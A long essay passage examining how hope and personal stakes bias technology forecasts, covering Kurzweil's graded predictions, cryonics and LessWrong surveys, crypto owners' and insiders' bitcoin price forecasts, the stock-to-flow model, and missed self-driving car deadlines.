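In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov, who seems to have admired Kurzweil, listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that his book contained 108 predictions for that year. He counted 89 as entirely correct and another 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a success rate of 94%. That October he published a review of each prediction, in which he counted 147 predictions and put his success rate at 86%.

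Stuart Armstrong recruited nine volunteers to grade the same book's predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues report that he split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to each volunteer in random order. The volunteers made 531 judgments on a five-point scale from true to false, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Other volunteers graded the statements under looser conditions through a website called Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers grade 105 statements about 2019, which produced 3,078 judgments.

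| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly so | False or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

(The remainder were "partially correct" in Kurzweil's gradings and impossible to decide in the others.)

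Kurzweil's tolerance for late arrivals explains little of the 44-point gap between his second grading and the nine volunteers'. He gave only 8% of his predictions the "essentially correct" label, which covered late arrivals, and the volunteers also allowed two years' grace. Some of the gap may come from the different ways of dividing the book into statements, but much of the rest seems to come from how he interpreted his own predictions.

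Kurzweil had predicted, for instance, that computer databases would hold patients' lifetime records. He marked this correct because the prediction "does not say that this is common or ubiquitous", although he cited a survey in which only 38% of American doctors used even partial electronic records. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. He marked that correct too because image sensors and similar devices used them, while quoting analysts who expected one leading type to reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie complained that Kurzweil called his critics' literal readings myopic and then defended himself by appealing to the precise wording of his predictions.

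Kurzweil may have believed all of these grades. Kunda found that motivated reasoners need a reasonable justification, but one is easy to find when a prediction is loosely worded, and no later event could prove his grades wrong. His later account of the score is harder to defend. AI for Good, a platform run by the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes him as saying that "86% were correct to the year" of his 147 predictions. In 2010 he had counted 78%, because the other 8% had not come true by the end of 2009.

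The volunteers' grading also had weaknesses. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil*, the post in which Armstrong announced the first results, suggested that graders might not know how far some technologies had already spread, and would naturally judge Kurzweil less charitably than he judged himself. One reader proposed showing the graders Kurzweil's arguments to see whether their grades changed, which would be a good test. Even so, two groups with no stake in the book each put his success rate at less than half of what he claimed.

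### How good a score of 42% is

Armstrong and colleagues called Kurzweil's 42% accuracy impressive, because many of his predictions were quite specific and random guessing would have got very few right. They were less impressed by how he graded himself, which suggested to them that he did not learn much from his mistakes. They advised paying more attention to his model than to his judgment.

But nobody in 1999 gave the same questions to a comparison group, and some of the questions were easy. The book predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so a failed forecast got half credit. The two predictions for 2019 that the graders rated most accurate were that there would still be a human underclass and that privacy would still be a political problem despite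 near-unbreakable encryption, though Armstrong thought the second was far from obvious in 1999. Rennie made a related complaint about Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 forecast of an online society, pointing out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

The grades also can't show directly whether Kurzweil tends to predict dates that are too early. Nearly all of his predictions are that something will exist by a certain year. He is wrong if it arrives five years after that year but right if it arrives five years before, so almost every error the grades can reveal is a date that was too early. His forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 was a year too late, but it counts as a success.

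The fall from 42% for 2009 to about 24% for 2019 is more informative, because the graders used the same scale. A forecaster who was always ten years too early might do badly on both dates, but one who expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does would fall further behind as the horizon lengthened. Readers of the 2019 results proposed both patterns. Under the first, most of the predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029, and under the second by 2039. Armstrong doubted that the errors would be so regular. He also suspected that most people's forecasts from 1999 would have done a lot worse. Two of the failed predictions came true within months of the deadline because the pandemic, rather than accelerating returns, moved most teaching and meetings online.

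### Computing against medicine and nanotechnology

Armstrong's published totals combine all fields. The only comparison by field comes from a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who had graded the earlier predictions himself. He thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software, and that this pattern was even stronger in the predictions for 2019. The predictions about live captions, speech transcription and translation apps came true only in the last few years before the deadline, and in his view nobody extrapolating from the translation software of 1999 would have expected them to. Kurzweil had also predicted wide use of massively parallel neural networks, which many people at the time would have dismissed.

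Kurzweil's worst failures were among his hardware predictions. All the graders agreed that five of his statements about 2019 were false, and all five concerned virtual reality. They included phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. In nanotechnology, he expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a prevalent form of computer circuitry, but chips are still made of silicon.

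Kurzweil marked eight of his ten medical predictions for 2009 correct and the other two partially correct. One of the eight was that bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll from cancer and heart disease. As evidence he cited falling death rates, including a drop in American cancer deaths from 200.7 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007. But he attributed much of the improvement to better imaging and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he described as early examples of bioengineering. Deaths had therefore fallen mostly for reasons other than the bioengineered treatments he had predicted.

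The book was bolder about cancer in its fictional passages. A character from the future tells Kurzweil that his forecast was too modest, because new drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he was not willing to predict this. IEEE Spectrum called this having it both ways, since readers come away with the hopeful forecast even though he can be graded only on the cautious one.

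Armstrong and colleagues argue that the method should work better for computers. They test a proposed law by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Computing power has kept growing through several changes of technology, and it is hard to think of a small accident that would have stopped it. Kurzweil's full law also covers the evolution of life and the whole history of technology, where a meteor strike or a second Black Death could have shifted the dates enormously. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the wider law.

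By 2010 Kurzweil was arguing that medicine had become an information technology, because scientists could now read the genome and design drugs on computers. He expected its methods to become a million times more powerful for the same cost within 20 years. The cost of reading DNA had been halving every year. But cheaper sequencing does not shorten clinical trials to the same degree, and a trend in one input is little help in predicting how soon patients will live longer.

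Kurzweil's record looks worst in biology and nanotechnology, where a transhumanist has the most to hope for. Desirability bias would produce this pattern, but so would ignorance, because Kurzweil was an expert in computing and not in biology. His record alone can't separate the two explanations. A cell biologist with the same hopes, or a computer engineer with no wish to live forever, would make a better comparison.

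### The date of 2029

Kurzweil's most famous forecast, human-level AI in 2029, has looked extreme for most of the time since he made it. In 2010 IEEE Spectrum reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the date highly unrealistic, because no one had more than a faint idea of how to build such a system. The median forecast in the surveys of AI researchers described in the previous section has since moved closer to Kurzweil's, from 32 years later than his date in the 2016 survey to 18 years later in the 2023 survey, and prediction markets have come closer still.

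In late 2026, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is a little over three years away. It is on the early side of informed opinion but no longer far outside it. He could win his bet with Kapor and still be wrong about human-level AI, because the bet requires only that a computer pass the Turing test.

His account of how it would happen has held up less well. He expected researchers to reverse-engineer the human brain first and build the AI from what they learned. Today's leading systems were instead built by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. He was right that cheap computing would matter a great deal, and he based that part of the forecast on a trend he had measured. A reader who dismissed his date because he wanted to live for ever would also have dismissed that evidence.

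### Living longer by a year every year

Kurzweil has also given dates for the end of ageing. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. After that, a person's remaining life expectancy would rise each year instead of falling. Transhumanists call this longevity escape velocity.

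The forecast failed, and its starting figure of 0.5 years per year was already too high. American life expectancy was then growing by about 0.2 years per year, and the world's by about 0.3, partly because poor countries were catching up. Reaching 1 from 0.2 takes more than two doublings, instead of the one needed from 0.5. Kurzweil could have plotted published life-expectancy figures, as he did figures for computer chips, and he would have seen roughly steady or slowing growth. By 2016 he was giving 2029 as the date, which made the wait 13 years instead of the original 10.

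In the mid-2000s Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist who did much to popularise the idea of escape velocity, said that with enough funding, scientists could probably achieve "robust mouse rejuvenation" within about ten years. He meant treating two-year-old mice, which would normally live one more year, so that they lived three more. Nobody did this within ten years, but de Grey never got funding on the scale he had asked for, so a defender can say that the forecast's condition was never met. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity in humans by 2036.

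Making a forecast conditional on funding, as de Grey does, is reasonable because research costs money. But it also turns the forecast into an appeal for donations, since the audience can bring the date closer by giving. Anyone who wants to hold such a forecaster to account needs his estimate of how likely the funding is as well.

### What cryonics practitioners expect

Someone who expects to die in 2060 has to hope for longevity escape velocity before then, but a body preserved by cryonics can be kept for centuries. Hope should therefore do less to make cryonicists predict an early revival and more to raise their estimate of the chance that preservation works at all.

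McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work on biostasis, which covers cryonics and related methods such as preservation with chemical fixatives. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025 and received 22 responses. Most respondents did research, 41% had a role in preserving patients, and 23% had a role in funding or investment. More than half had spent at least ten years in the field.

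The researchers found respondents through their own contacts and among the speakers at a biostasis conference. They warn that selection probably makes practitioners more optimistic than scientists at large. The researchers' financial interests are another concern, because several of them work for organisations that preserve people or promote preservation, including the Alcor Life Extension Foundation. The published results were anonymous, however, so respondents had less reason to overstate strategically.

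For each technical milestone, respondents gave the period by which they saw a 50% chance of success and the period by which they saw a 90% chance. The published percentages show roughly where the middle respondent fell:

| Milestone | Middle respondent's 50% date | How the answers spread |
|---|---|---|
| Cool a mammal's brain and recover normal electrical activity | By 2040 | 80% of respondents were 90% confident by 2100 |
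| Preserve the connections throughout human brains, using cold alone | 2040–2050 | 39% put the 50% date by 2040, and all put it by 2070 |
| Cool and revive a whole laboratory animal in good health | By 2050 | Half put their 90% date after 2100 or never |
| Cool and revive a human patient in good health | After 2050 but by 2100 | 70% put their 90% date after 2100 or never |

Few of these people expect anyone to revive a frozen patient during their own working lives. They give earlier dates for laboratory results that they or their colleagues might produce. All of them saw at least an even chance that researchers would preserve the connections throughout human brains by 2040, using a method that combines fixatives and cold. The method had already worked in pigs and rabbits. The earlier dates could reflect inside knowledge or the planning fallacy, and the outcome will start to show which within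 fifteen years.

They also acknowledged that preservation could fail. McKenzie and colleagues asked each respondent to imagine being preserved within the next month, or to think of someone else who had signed up, and to estimate how likely it was that each of eleven problems would by itself prevent revival. The average estimate was 38% for preservation that is inadequate even under ideal conditions, 36% for dying too far from a provider, 35% for a badly performed procedure and 33% for the failure of the organisation storing the body. The average for human extinction during storage was 32%, and several respondents mentioned AI as a danger.

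Promotional material would be unlikely to include this list of eleven problems. The figures imply that the average chance of revival is at most about 62%, because revival requires avoiding even the most likely problem. If the problems were independent, the chance would be about 2%. McKenzie and colleagues warn against multiplying the figures because the problems are strongly correlated, so the average chance their respondents actually believe in could be almost anywhere below 62%.

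A separate question left out most of those problems. Respondents estimated how likely it was that technology would ever be able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, assuming that the storage organisations survived. The average estimate was 62% for whole brain emulation (uploading from a scan of the brain), 53% for rebuilding the brain with molecular machines, and 23% for repairing its cells in place. Respondents disagreed about whether an emulation would be the same person, so some who thought it feasible may not regard it as survival.

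### The neuroscientists' answers

Neuroscientists have less at stake. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, about 70% of whom agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. Of the 21 biostasis practitioners who answered a similar question, 17 (81%) agreed. With so few practitioners, the difference could easily be due to chance. On this point, the scientific premise of biostasis is close to mainstream opinion.

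The neuroscientists gave a median probability of about 40% that any long-term memories could in principle be extracted from a static record of a brain's structure. The practitioners' figure for emulation was much higher, at 62%, even though reviving a person sounds harder than recovering a few memories. But the 62% is a mean, which a few very confident people can raise, while the 40% is a median. The practitioners were also assuming a distant future in which technology had developed as far as it could. The two figures are consistent with some excess optimism among practitioners, perhaps from selection alone, but they don't measure it.

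The surveys are also not fully independent, because Kendziorra and McKenzie, who work in biostasis, co-wrote both. Neuroscientists who found the subject absurd may have ignored the invitation. Still, a median of 40% makes it hard to dismiss the practitioners' hopes as a fantasy that only people with a stake in it could take seriously.

### Believing in cryonics and signing up for it

Practitioners' work commits them to cryonics. Surveys of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI with many transhumanist members, included people with every degree of commitment. Respondents estimated how likely a person preserved today was to be revived, and reported whether they had signed up to be preserved.

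The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, used the forum's 2013 survey to compare 93 newcomers with 134 veterans. The newcomers had joined within the past six months and had no karma (points that other users award for good posts), while the veterans had been members for over two years and had more than 1,000 points. *LessWrong and cryonics*, a later statistical analysis, reports his results. On average, newcomers gave cryonics a 21% chance of working and veterans gave it 15%, but 13% of the veterans had signed up and none of the newcomers had. The previous year's survey showed the same pattern, with estimates of 15% and 12%.

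Alexander's explanation was that veterans had learned to act on their beliefs, while newcomers found the idea intriguing but did nothing about it. A 15% chance of a very long life may be well worth the price of cryonics, just as a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of a million dollars would be worth far more than a dollar. If he was right, signing up is weak evidence that someone is credulous.

The comparison of averages can mislead, however. The veterans might consist of a few optimists who had all signed up and many pessimists who had not, and the average would hide the split. Mitchell Porter raised this possibility, and the data partly bore him out. Another reader broke down the answers of 123 veterans, using a slightly different definition:

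| Veterans' position on signing up | People | Average estimate | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not want to | 32 | 0.8% | 1% |
| Still considering it | 44 | 7% | 5% |
| Would like to but have not | 29 | 32% | 25% |
| Have signed up | 18 | 27% | 21.5% |

These figures agree well with Alexander's. Their overall average is about 14%, and 18 people is 13% of his 134 veterans. But they show that veterans who signed up were far more hopeful than the rest, whose combined average was 12%. The difference he found between newcomers and veterans was also statistically weak, since chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten. And the newcomers had been on the forum for an average of 1.3 months, which is little time to save up and sign up. According to a later comment beneath his post, he no longer endorses it.

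*LessWrong and cryonics* combined the surveys from 2009 to 2014, which had 3,920 responses in total, about 64% of them complete enough to use. People's estimates correlated weakly (0.27) with how far along they were toward signing up. Karma correlated even more weakly with signing up (0.06), and its correlation with the estimates was −0.04. So the pattern that Alexander saw appeared in the larger sample, but only weakly.

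People who had paid for cryonics gave it slightly lower odds on average than people who wanted to sign up but had not yet done so, though with groups of 18 and 29 people the difference means little. The forum's most established members also gave no higher odds than its newcomers. If identity drove belief, one would expect the highest estimates from people who had paid for cryonics and told their families. Belonging to the group seems to have affected what members did more than the probability they stated. Some may have signed up because their friends had, or because they finally had the money, without becoming more hopeful.

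Wanting cryonics and believing in it were much more closely linked. Veterans who did not want cryonics gave it a median chance of 1%, while those who wanted it gave 20% or more. As with the supporters of Roosevelt and Hoover, the gap doesn't show whether the desire or the belief came first. The combined analysis excluded people who said they had answered an earlier survey, so it can't follow anyone's estimate over time to find out.

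## Cryptocurrency owners and the price of bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency that people can hold and send without a bank. A network of computers keeps a shared record of ownership, called a blockchain, and the software limits the supply to 21 million bitcoins. Bitcoin appeared in 2009, and many other cryptocurrencies have followed. Some owners hope that the technology will free people from banks and governments, and all of them gain if the price rises. Their price forecasts are much easier to check than cryonicists' forecasts, because anyone can look up the price on the day a forecast falls due.

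### What owners and non-owners expected

*Do You Even Crypto, Bro?* (Weber, Candia and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of American households in a consumer panel run by the research company Nielsen. Between 15,000 and 25,000 of the panel's roughly 80,000 households answer each quarterly survey. In the third quarter of 2021, crypto owners expected crypto to return 22% on average over the next year, while non-owners expected 7%.

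There was no such gap for stocks, bonds or gold. In 2022, for example, gold owners expected gold to return 9.9%, and non-owners expected 10.3%. Crypto may be different because people have little to judge it by. A share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits, but people disagree about whether bitcoin has any underlying value. The experiments on wishful thinking also found the largest effects where the evidence was ambiguous.

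When asked for a number for crypto, 87% of non-owners and 54% of owners answered "I don't know", so the 22% and 7% come from the more confident members of each group.

One can score the forecasts by comparing the price on a date in the survey quarter with the price a year later. The starting prices below come from Webster's *Bitcoin Price in 2021*. The price for 1 August 2022 comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Coinbase Bitcoin (CBBTCUSD)*, and the other end prices come from StatMuse's *monthly btc price 2022*.

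| Year beginning | Price at start | Price a year later | Change | Owners' forecast too high by | Non-owners' forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2021 | $33,572 | $19,820 | −41% | 63 points | 48 points |
| 1 August 2021 | $39,975 | $23,250 | −42% | 64 points | 49 points |
| 1 September 2021 | $48,847 | $20,050 | −59% | 81 points | 66 points |
| 1 October 2021 | $48,117 | $19,431 | −60% | 82 points | 67 points |

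Both groups expected a gain and were badly wrong, the owners by 15 points more. The survey question covered cryptocurrency in general, but other coins did no better on the whole. Between August 2021 and August 2022, Ethereum's total market value fell by 37% and Dogecoin's by 77%.

A single year is a weak test of a forecast about something as volatile as bitcoin. Bitcoin rose 28% over the following year, to $29,676 on 1 August 2023, according to *Bitcoin Price in 2023*. From August 2021 to the end of 2025, it rose by an average of about 19% a year, not far below the 22% that owners had expected for the first year. (The average is 24% if the period starts in July and 14% if it starts in September.) The owners' forecast was wrong for the year in question, but someone who scored them over four years might conclude that they had understood bitcoin better than the non-owners.

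### Whether hope or ownership comes first

Crypto owners may be optimistic about it because they own it, or they may have bought it because they were already optimistic. Owners had reason to hope, since about a fifth of them had more than half of their financial wealth in crypto. They might also have given high numbers to justify having bought it. But owning crypto is voluntary, so one would expect owners to be people who thought it a good investment, just as research fields attract people who are optimistic about them.

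Expectations and ownership were closely linked for a survey of this kind. A person's expected return explained 10.6% of the variation in who owned crypto, more than age, sex, income, politics and every other recorded characteristic combined (8.6%). For stocks, bonds and gold, those characteristics explained about five to seven times as much as people's expectations about returns and risk. But the correlation is equally consistent with high expectations leading people to buy crypto and with owning crypto raising their expectations.

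In the second quarter of 2025, Weber and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether beliefs affect buying. They gave randomly chosen respondents one piece of information and a control group none. Some respondents read that bitcoin had risen 14.3% in the past year, and others saw a graph of its price. The remaining groups learned about the S&P 500 index of large American companies, the volatile shares of the retailer GameStop, or forecast inflation.

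Respondents who read the 14.3% figure raised their forecast of crypto returns by 3.3 percentage points relative to the control group, and those who saw the graph raised theirs by 1.2 points. Both groups wanted to hold about 2 percentage points more of their wealth in crypto than the control group, which wanted to hold 4.3% on average. About 11% of respondents had owned crypto before the experiment, and in a later survey the two groups were about 2.5 percentage points more likely than the control group to own some.

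These results support the view that hope leads people to buy, but the evidence that higher forecasts lead to buying is weaker than it looks. People who saw the S&P 500 graph were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to own crypto later, though the graph had not raised their forecasts of crypto returns.

Another problem is that the questionnaire includes an instruction to keep people who said they knew too little about crypto out of the two groups that learned about bitcoin and the one that saw GameStop's graph. Desired crypto holdings rose by about 2 points in those same three groups. People who know nothing about crypto presumably want little of it, so leaving them out would raise a group's average even if the information had no effect. Weber and colleagues describe the assignment as random and report results for some uninformed people in all three groups, so perhaps the survey company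 did not follow the instruction fully. The rise in expected returns is more trustworthy, because it was measured by comparing each person's answers before and after the information.

The experiment can't show whether owning crypto also makes people more hopeful. To test that, researchers would have to give bitcoin to randomly chosen people and see whether their forecasts rose. The World Cup experiment similarly gave people a stake in football teams, which raised their forecasts, though perhaps only by drawing their attention. Hopeful people could buy crypto and then grow more hopeful because they own it.

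### Politics and the wish to support the technology

In 2021, supporters of the Libertarian Party were 7.5 percentage points more likely to own crypto than otherwise similar Democrats, while Republicans hardly differed from Democrats. But libertarians were also 7.4 points more likely to own gold, 5.3 points more likely to own stocks and 3.4 points more likely to own bonds, so much of the link between libertarian politics and crypto may reflect a general taste for investing. Age made a larger difference than party, with people over 60 being 13 points less likely to own crypto than people aged 40 or under.

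When Weber and colleagues asked owners why they held cryptocurrency, the most common reason was that they expected its value to rise, followed by that they wanted to diversify their investments. Wanting to support the development of cryptocurrency was also fairly common.

*Political, economic, and governance attitudes of blockchain users* (Korpas, Frey and Tan, 2023) gives a different picture of more committed users, based on 3,710 responses collected between September 2021 and March 2022. When asked about their goal in crypto, 39% chose creating social change or disrupting the industry, and 29% chose making as much money as possible. A slight majority nonetheless regarded crypto as mainly an economic technology rather than a political philosophy or lifestyle. About 42% called themselves liberal or left-wing, 14% conservative or right-wing, and most of the rest neither, a more varied mix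 than the libertarian stereotype suggests.

Korpas and colleagues recruited participants through blockchain forums, conferences and social media. They presented the survey as a quiz that sorted people into factions such as "cryptopunk", with a digital collectible as a reward. Such a quiz probably attracts people for whom crypto is part of their identity, which may be why respondents put social change ahead of profit. Together, the two surveys suggest that identity matters more to an active minority than to the typical owner.

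Neither result shows that identity raises anyone's price forecast. A direct test would compare the returns expected by owners who want to support the technology with those expected by owners who only want to make money. The LessWrong surveys on cryonics found little sign of such an effect.

### Insiders' forecasts for the end of 2025

Prominent people in the industry made much bolder forecasts than the average owner. DL News' *Just how bad were 2025 Bitcoin price predictions* (2025) reviewed those of Arthur Hayes, Tom Lee and Michael Saylor. Reuters' *Bitcoin set for first yearly loss since 2022* (2025) reported that bitcoin was trading at $87,474 on 31 December, more than 6% lower than at the start of the year.

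| Forecaster | Stake | Date of forecast | Price forecast for end of 2025 | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Lee | Ran the research firm Fundstrat; from June, chaired a company that bought over $12.1 billion of Ethereum's currency | January 2025 | $250,000 | 2.9 |
| Michael Saylor | Co-founded Strategy, the largest corporate owner of bitcoin, with over $59 billion of it | 29 October 2025 | About $150,000 | 1.7 |
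| Arthur Hayes | Co-founded the crypto exchange BitMEX | Late November 2025 | $200,000 | 2.3 |

Bitcoin peaked at a record $126,080 in October, well below all three figures. A January forecast of no change would have been off by only about 7%.

Hayes lowered his forecast to $150,000 in May, then raised it back to $200,000 in November, when the price was below $90,000 and would have had to more than double in about a month. "If I'm wrong, it doesn't matter," he said on a podcast. Someone in that position has little reason to be careful, although the remark doesn't show whether he believed his forecast.

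Lee cut his forecast to $200,000 in September and then, by the end of November, to above $100,000. He also moved the deadline. On 21 November, Bloomberg's *Tom Lee Sees Bitcoin as High as $200,000* (2025) gave the end of January 2026 as his date for that price. Ten days before the new deadline, bitcoin was at $89,936, according to FRED.

Saylor's figure is the most interesting because his company used it in its profit guidance. In its third-quarter results, Strategy (2025) told investors to expect net income of $24 billion for the year, on the assumption that bitcoin would end the year at $150,000. Careless profit guidance is riskier than a careless remark on a podcast, and Strategy had also bet its own money on bitcoin rising, which is some evidence that Saylor believed the forecast. But optimistic guidance also supports a company's share price, so the guidance doesn't rule out strategic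 overstatement.

Some forecasters with less obvious stakes made the same mistake. ForkLog, a crypto news site, reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein and the bank Standard Chartered also expected a price of about $200,000 by the end of 2025, as did Bitwise, which sells crypto funds. These firms may have had clients to please, but their agreement suggests that forecasters were copying each other or relying on the same arguments, such as the election of a president friendly to crypto. *Bernstein Says $125,000 by December* (Daodu, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Bernstein was forecasting a more modest $125,000 for that December, which still required a 45% rise in under three months.

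Less dramatic forecasts did better. DL News' *How Bitcoin predictions from Cathie Wood, Mike Novogratz, and Michael Saylor* (2024) mentions that the crypto analyst Noelle Acheson expected bitcoin to pass $125,000 in 2025, and that the investment firm VanEck expected new highs. Both forecasts came true, though only briefly. Predicting a price that bitcoin will touch at some point in a year is easier than predicting its price on the last day. Still, a reader who remembers only the $200,000 forecasts has a sample skewed by publication bias.

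### The stock-to-flow model

Many bitcoin enthusiasts based their forecasts on the stock-to-flow model, which an anonymous Dutch investor who writes as PlanB published in March 2019. The model treats scarcity as the source of bitcoin's value. The stock is the number of bitcoins that exist, and the flow is the number that the network creates in a year. The ratio of stock to flow is the number of years it would take to produce the existing stock at the current rate. Gold has a high ratio, and PlanB argued that this is why gold is valuable.

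Bitcoin's software cuts the flow in half about every four years, in an event called a halving, so the ratio roughly doubles each time. PlanB compared the ratio with bitcoin's past prices and found that bitcoin's total market value had grown roughly in proportion to the ratio to the power of 3.3. Since 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10, the model implies that bitcoin becomes about ten times as valuable after each halving.

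When bitcoin cost about $4,000, the model predicted a price of about $55,000 after the halving of May 2020. That was impressively close, as bitcoin was at $59,096 by April 2021. By then PlanB had produced a second version of the model with higher predictions, and in late 2020 he said he had no doubt that bitcoin would reach between $100,000 and $288,000 before December 2021. It peaked at a little over $68,000 that November and had fallen to $23,250 by August 2022.

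The next halving, in April 2024, was a harder test. Another tenfold rise would have taken the price from $55,000 to more than $500,000, but the record price set in 2025 was about a quarter of that.

The model failed for reasons its critics had pointed out early. It includes the supply of bitcoin but not the demand. The software fixes the dates of the halvings years ahead, so buyers who cared about scarcity could have paid for it in advance. The close fit to past prices was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the ratio and the price had both risen enormously over the same decade, and any two such series will match fairly well. The data also included only two halvings.

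A formula that fits the data closely gives motivated reasoners an unusually good justification and honest enthusiasts a real reason to be confident. CryptoSlate's *Which predictions landed this year?* (2025) credits a different, little-noticed model with fitting bitcoin's rise and fall in 2025. With so many models in circulation, one was likely to fit by luck.

### A sceptic's forecast and the early holders

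Detached experts have also been badly wrong about bitcoin. In March 2018 the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said bitcoin was much more likely to be worth $100 than $100,000 in ten years. Rogoff (2018) expected it to fall to "a tiny fraction" of its price at the time. His reason was that people used bitcoin very little for payments apart from money laundering and tax evasion, as reported in *Where Will Bitcoin Be in a Decade?* (Meyer, 2018).

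The ten years don't end until 2028, but Rogoff has already conceded that his forecast was wrong. According to The Defiant's *Harvard's Rogoff Concedes 2018 Bitcoin Call Miss as Price Tops $113,000*, he wrote in August 2025 that he had been "far too optimistic" about American regulators, whom he had expected to impose strict rules. By his own account, he overestimated the chance of something he wanted. Desirability bias may have made this sceptic's forecast too low, as it may have made the insiders' too high.

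Someone who ignored him and bought bitcoin on 1 October 2018, at the $6,573 recorded by FRED, had 13 times as much money at the end of 2025, a gain of about 43% a year. A believer who expected 22% a year in 2018 would have greatly underestimated the return.

This doesn't mean the believers understood everything better. Rogoff's observation about payments still seems sound for American households, who mostly hold crypto as an investment. Weber and colleagues found that coins designed for fast, cheap or anonymous transfers had far fewer owners than bitcoin. But Rogoff was wrong to infer that bitcoin's price would collapse. Bitcoin is also the obvious example to choose in hindsight because it is the largest success. Dogecoin's believers saw its market value fall from $73.8 billion in May 2021 to $10.2 billion in August 2022.

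### How belief moves a price

An asset's price depends directly on what people believe about it. If enough people buy bitcoin because they expect its price to rise, it rises. Weber and colleagues suggest that bubbles can form when a rising price leads people to expect further rises, which brings in new buyers who push the price up again.

For illustration, suppose good news raises the price of bitcoin by 10%, and each rise attracts enough new buyers to cause another rise half as large. Measured against the starting price, the rises are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to 20%, twice the effect of the news alone. More generally, if each rise causes another that is a fraction *g* of its size, the total is 1/(1 − *g*) times the original rise. If *g* is 0.9, the total is ten times the original rise, and if *g* is 1 or more, the price keeps climbing until the supply of new buyers runs out.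 Bad news can set off the same process in reverse.

A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can therefore help make a forecast come true by persuading people to believe it. Strategy raises money from investors and uses it to buy bitcoin, so investors who accept Saylor's forecasts help pay for purchases that support the price. An owner can also profit from a forecast that never comes true, by selling while others still believe it. This gives owners an unusually strong motive for strategic overstatement, though only 4% of owners in the 2021 household survey planned to sell, and 41% wanted to own more.

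Forecasts that bitcoin would reach $200,000 were common in early 2025, but the price fell over the year. If most investors had been confident of doubling their money by December, they would have bought at once and pushed the price far above $100,000 in January. It stayed near $100,000, which suggests that investors were much less sure than the people giving interviews. Readers can compare any price forecast with the current price in the same way, because the current price already reflects the hopes of people willing to act on them by investing.

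Hope can also speed up a technology by attracting money and staff. But even if donors had given de Grey all the funding he asked for, belief alone could not have made his mice live longer, whereas bitcoin's price can rise simply because more people want to buy it. The early holders correctly predicted what other people would pay for bitcoin, partly because they persuaded them to want it. But their gains are much weaker evidence that they were right about what the technology would do.

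## Self-driving cars and solar power

Unlike the price of bitcoin, progress in self-driving cars and solar power depends on engineering as well as belief. Advocates of both technologies made forecasts whose target dates have now passed. The people building self-driving cars gave dates that were nearly all too early. Environmental campaigners' forecasts for solar power were more accurate than those of the leading official energy agency, but even they usually underestimated its growth.

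### Promises about self-driving cars

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that one could "count on one hand" the years before ordinary people would experience self-driving cars, according to the forum thread *Predictions in mobility technology*. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, said that his eldest son was 11 and due to take a driving test in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" (BBC, *Google boss wants self-drive cars 'for son'*, 2015).

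Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has made more of these promises than anyone else. Reuters' *Elon Musk's late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025) traces them to 2015, when he said that autonomous cars would be available within three years. In February 2018 he told investors that a Tesla would probably drive itself across the United States within "three months, six months at the outside". Tesla had already missed a 2017 deadline for that drive, according to CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking*. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes his April 2019 promise that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". In July 2025 he expected autonomous ride-hailing to reach about half the American population by the end of that year, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026).

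Other company heads were about as hopeful, and the site techyes lists several of their missed deadlines.

| Forecaster | Made | What would happen | Promised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people experience self-driving cars | September 2017 | Happened late, from 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Autonomous cars are available | 2018 | Missed |
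| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | His son needs no driving licence | Autumn 2019 | Missed |
| Wang Jing, Baidu | 2015 | Baidu sells self-driving cars in China | 2020 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in driverless cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | February 2018 | A Tesla drives itself from coast to coast | August 2018 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 |
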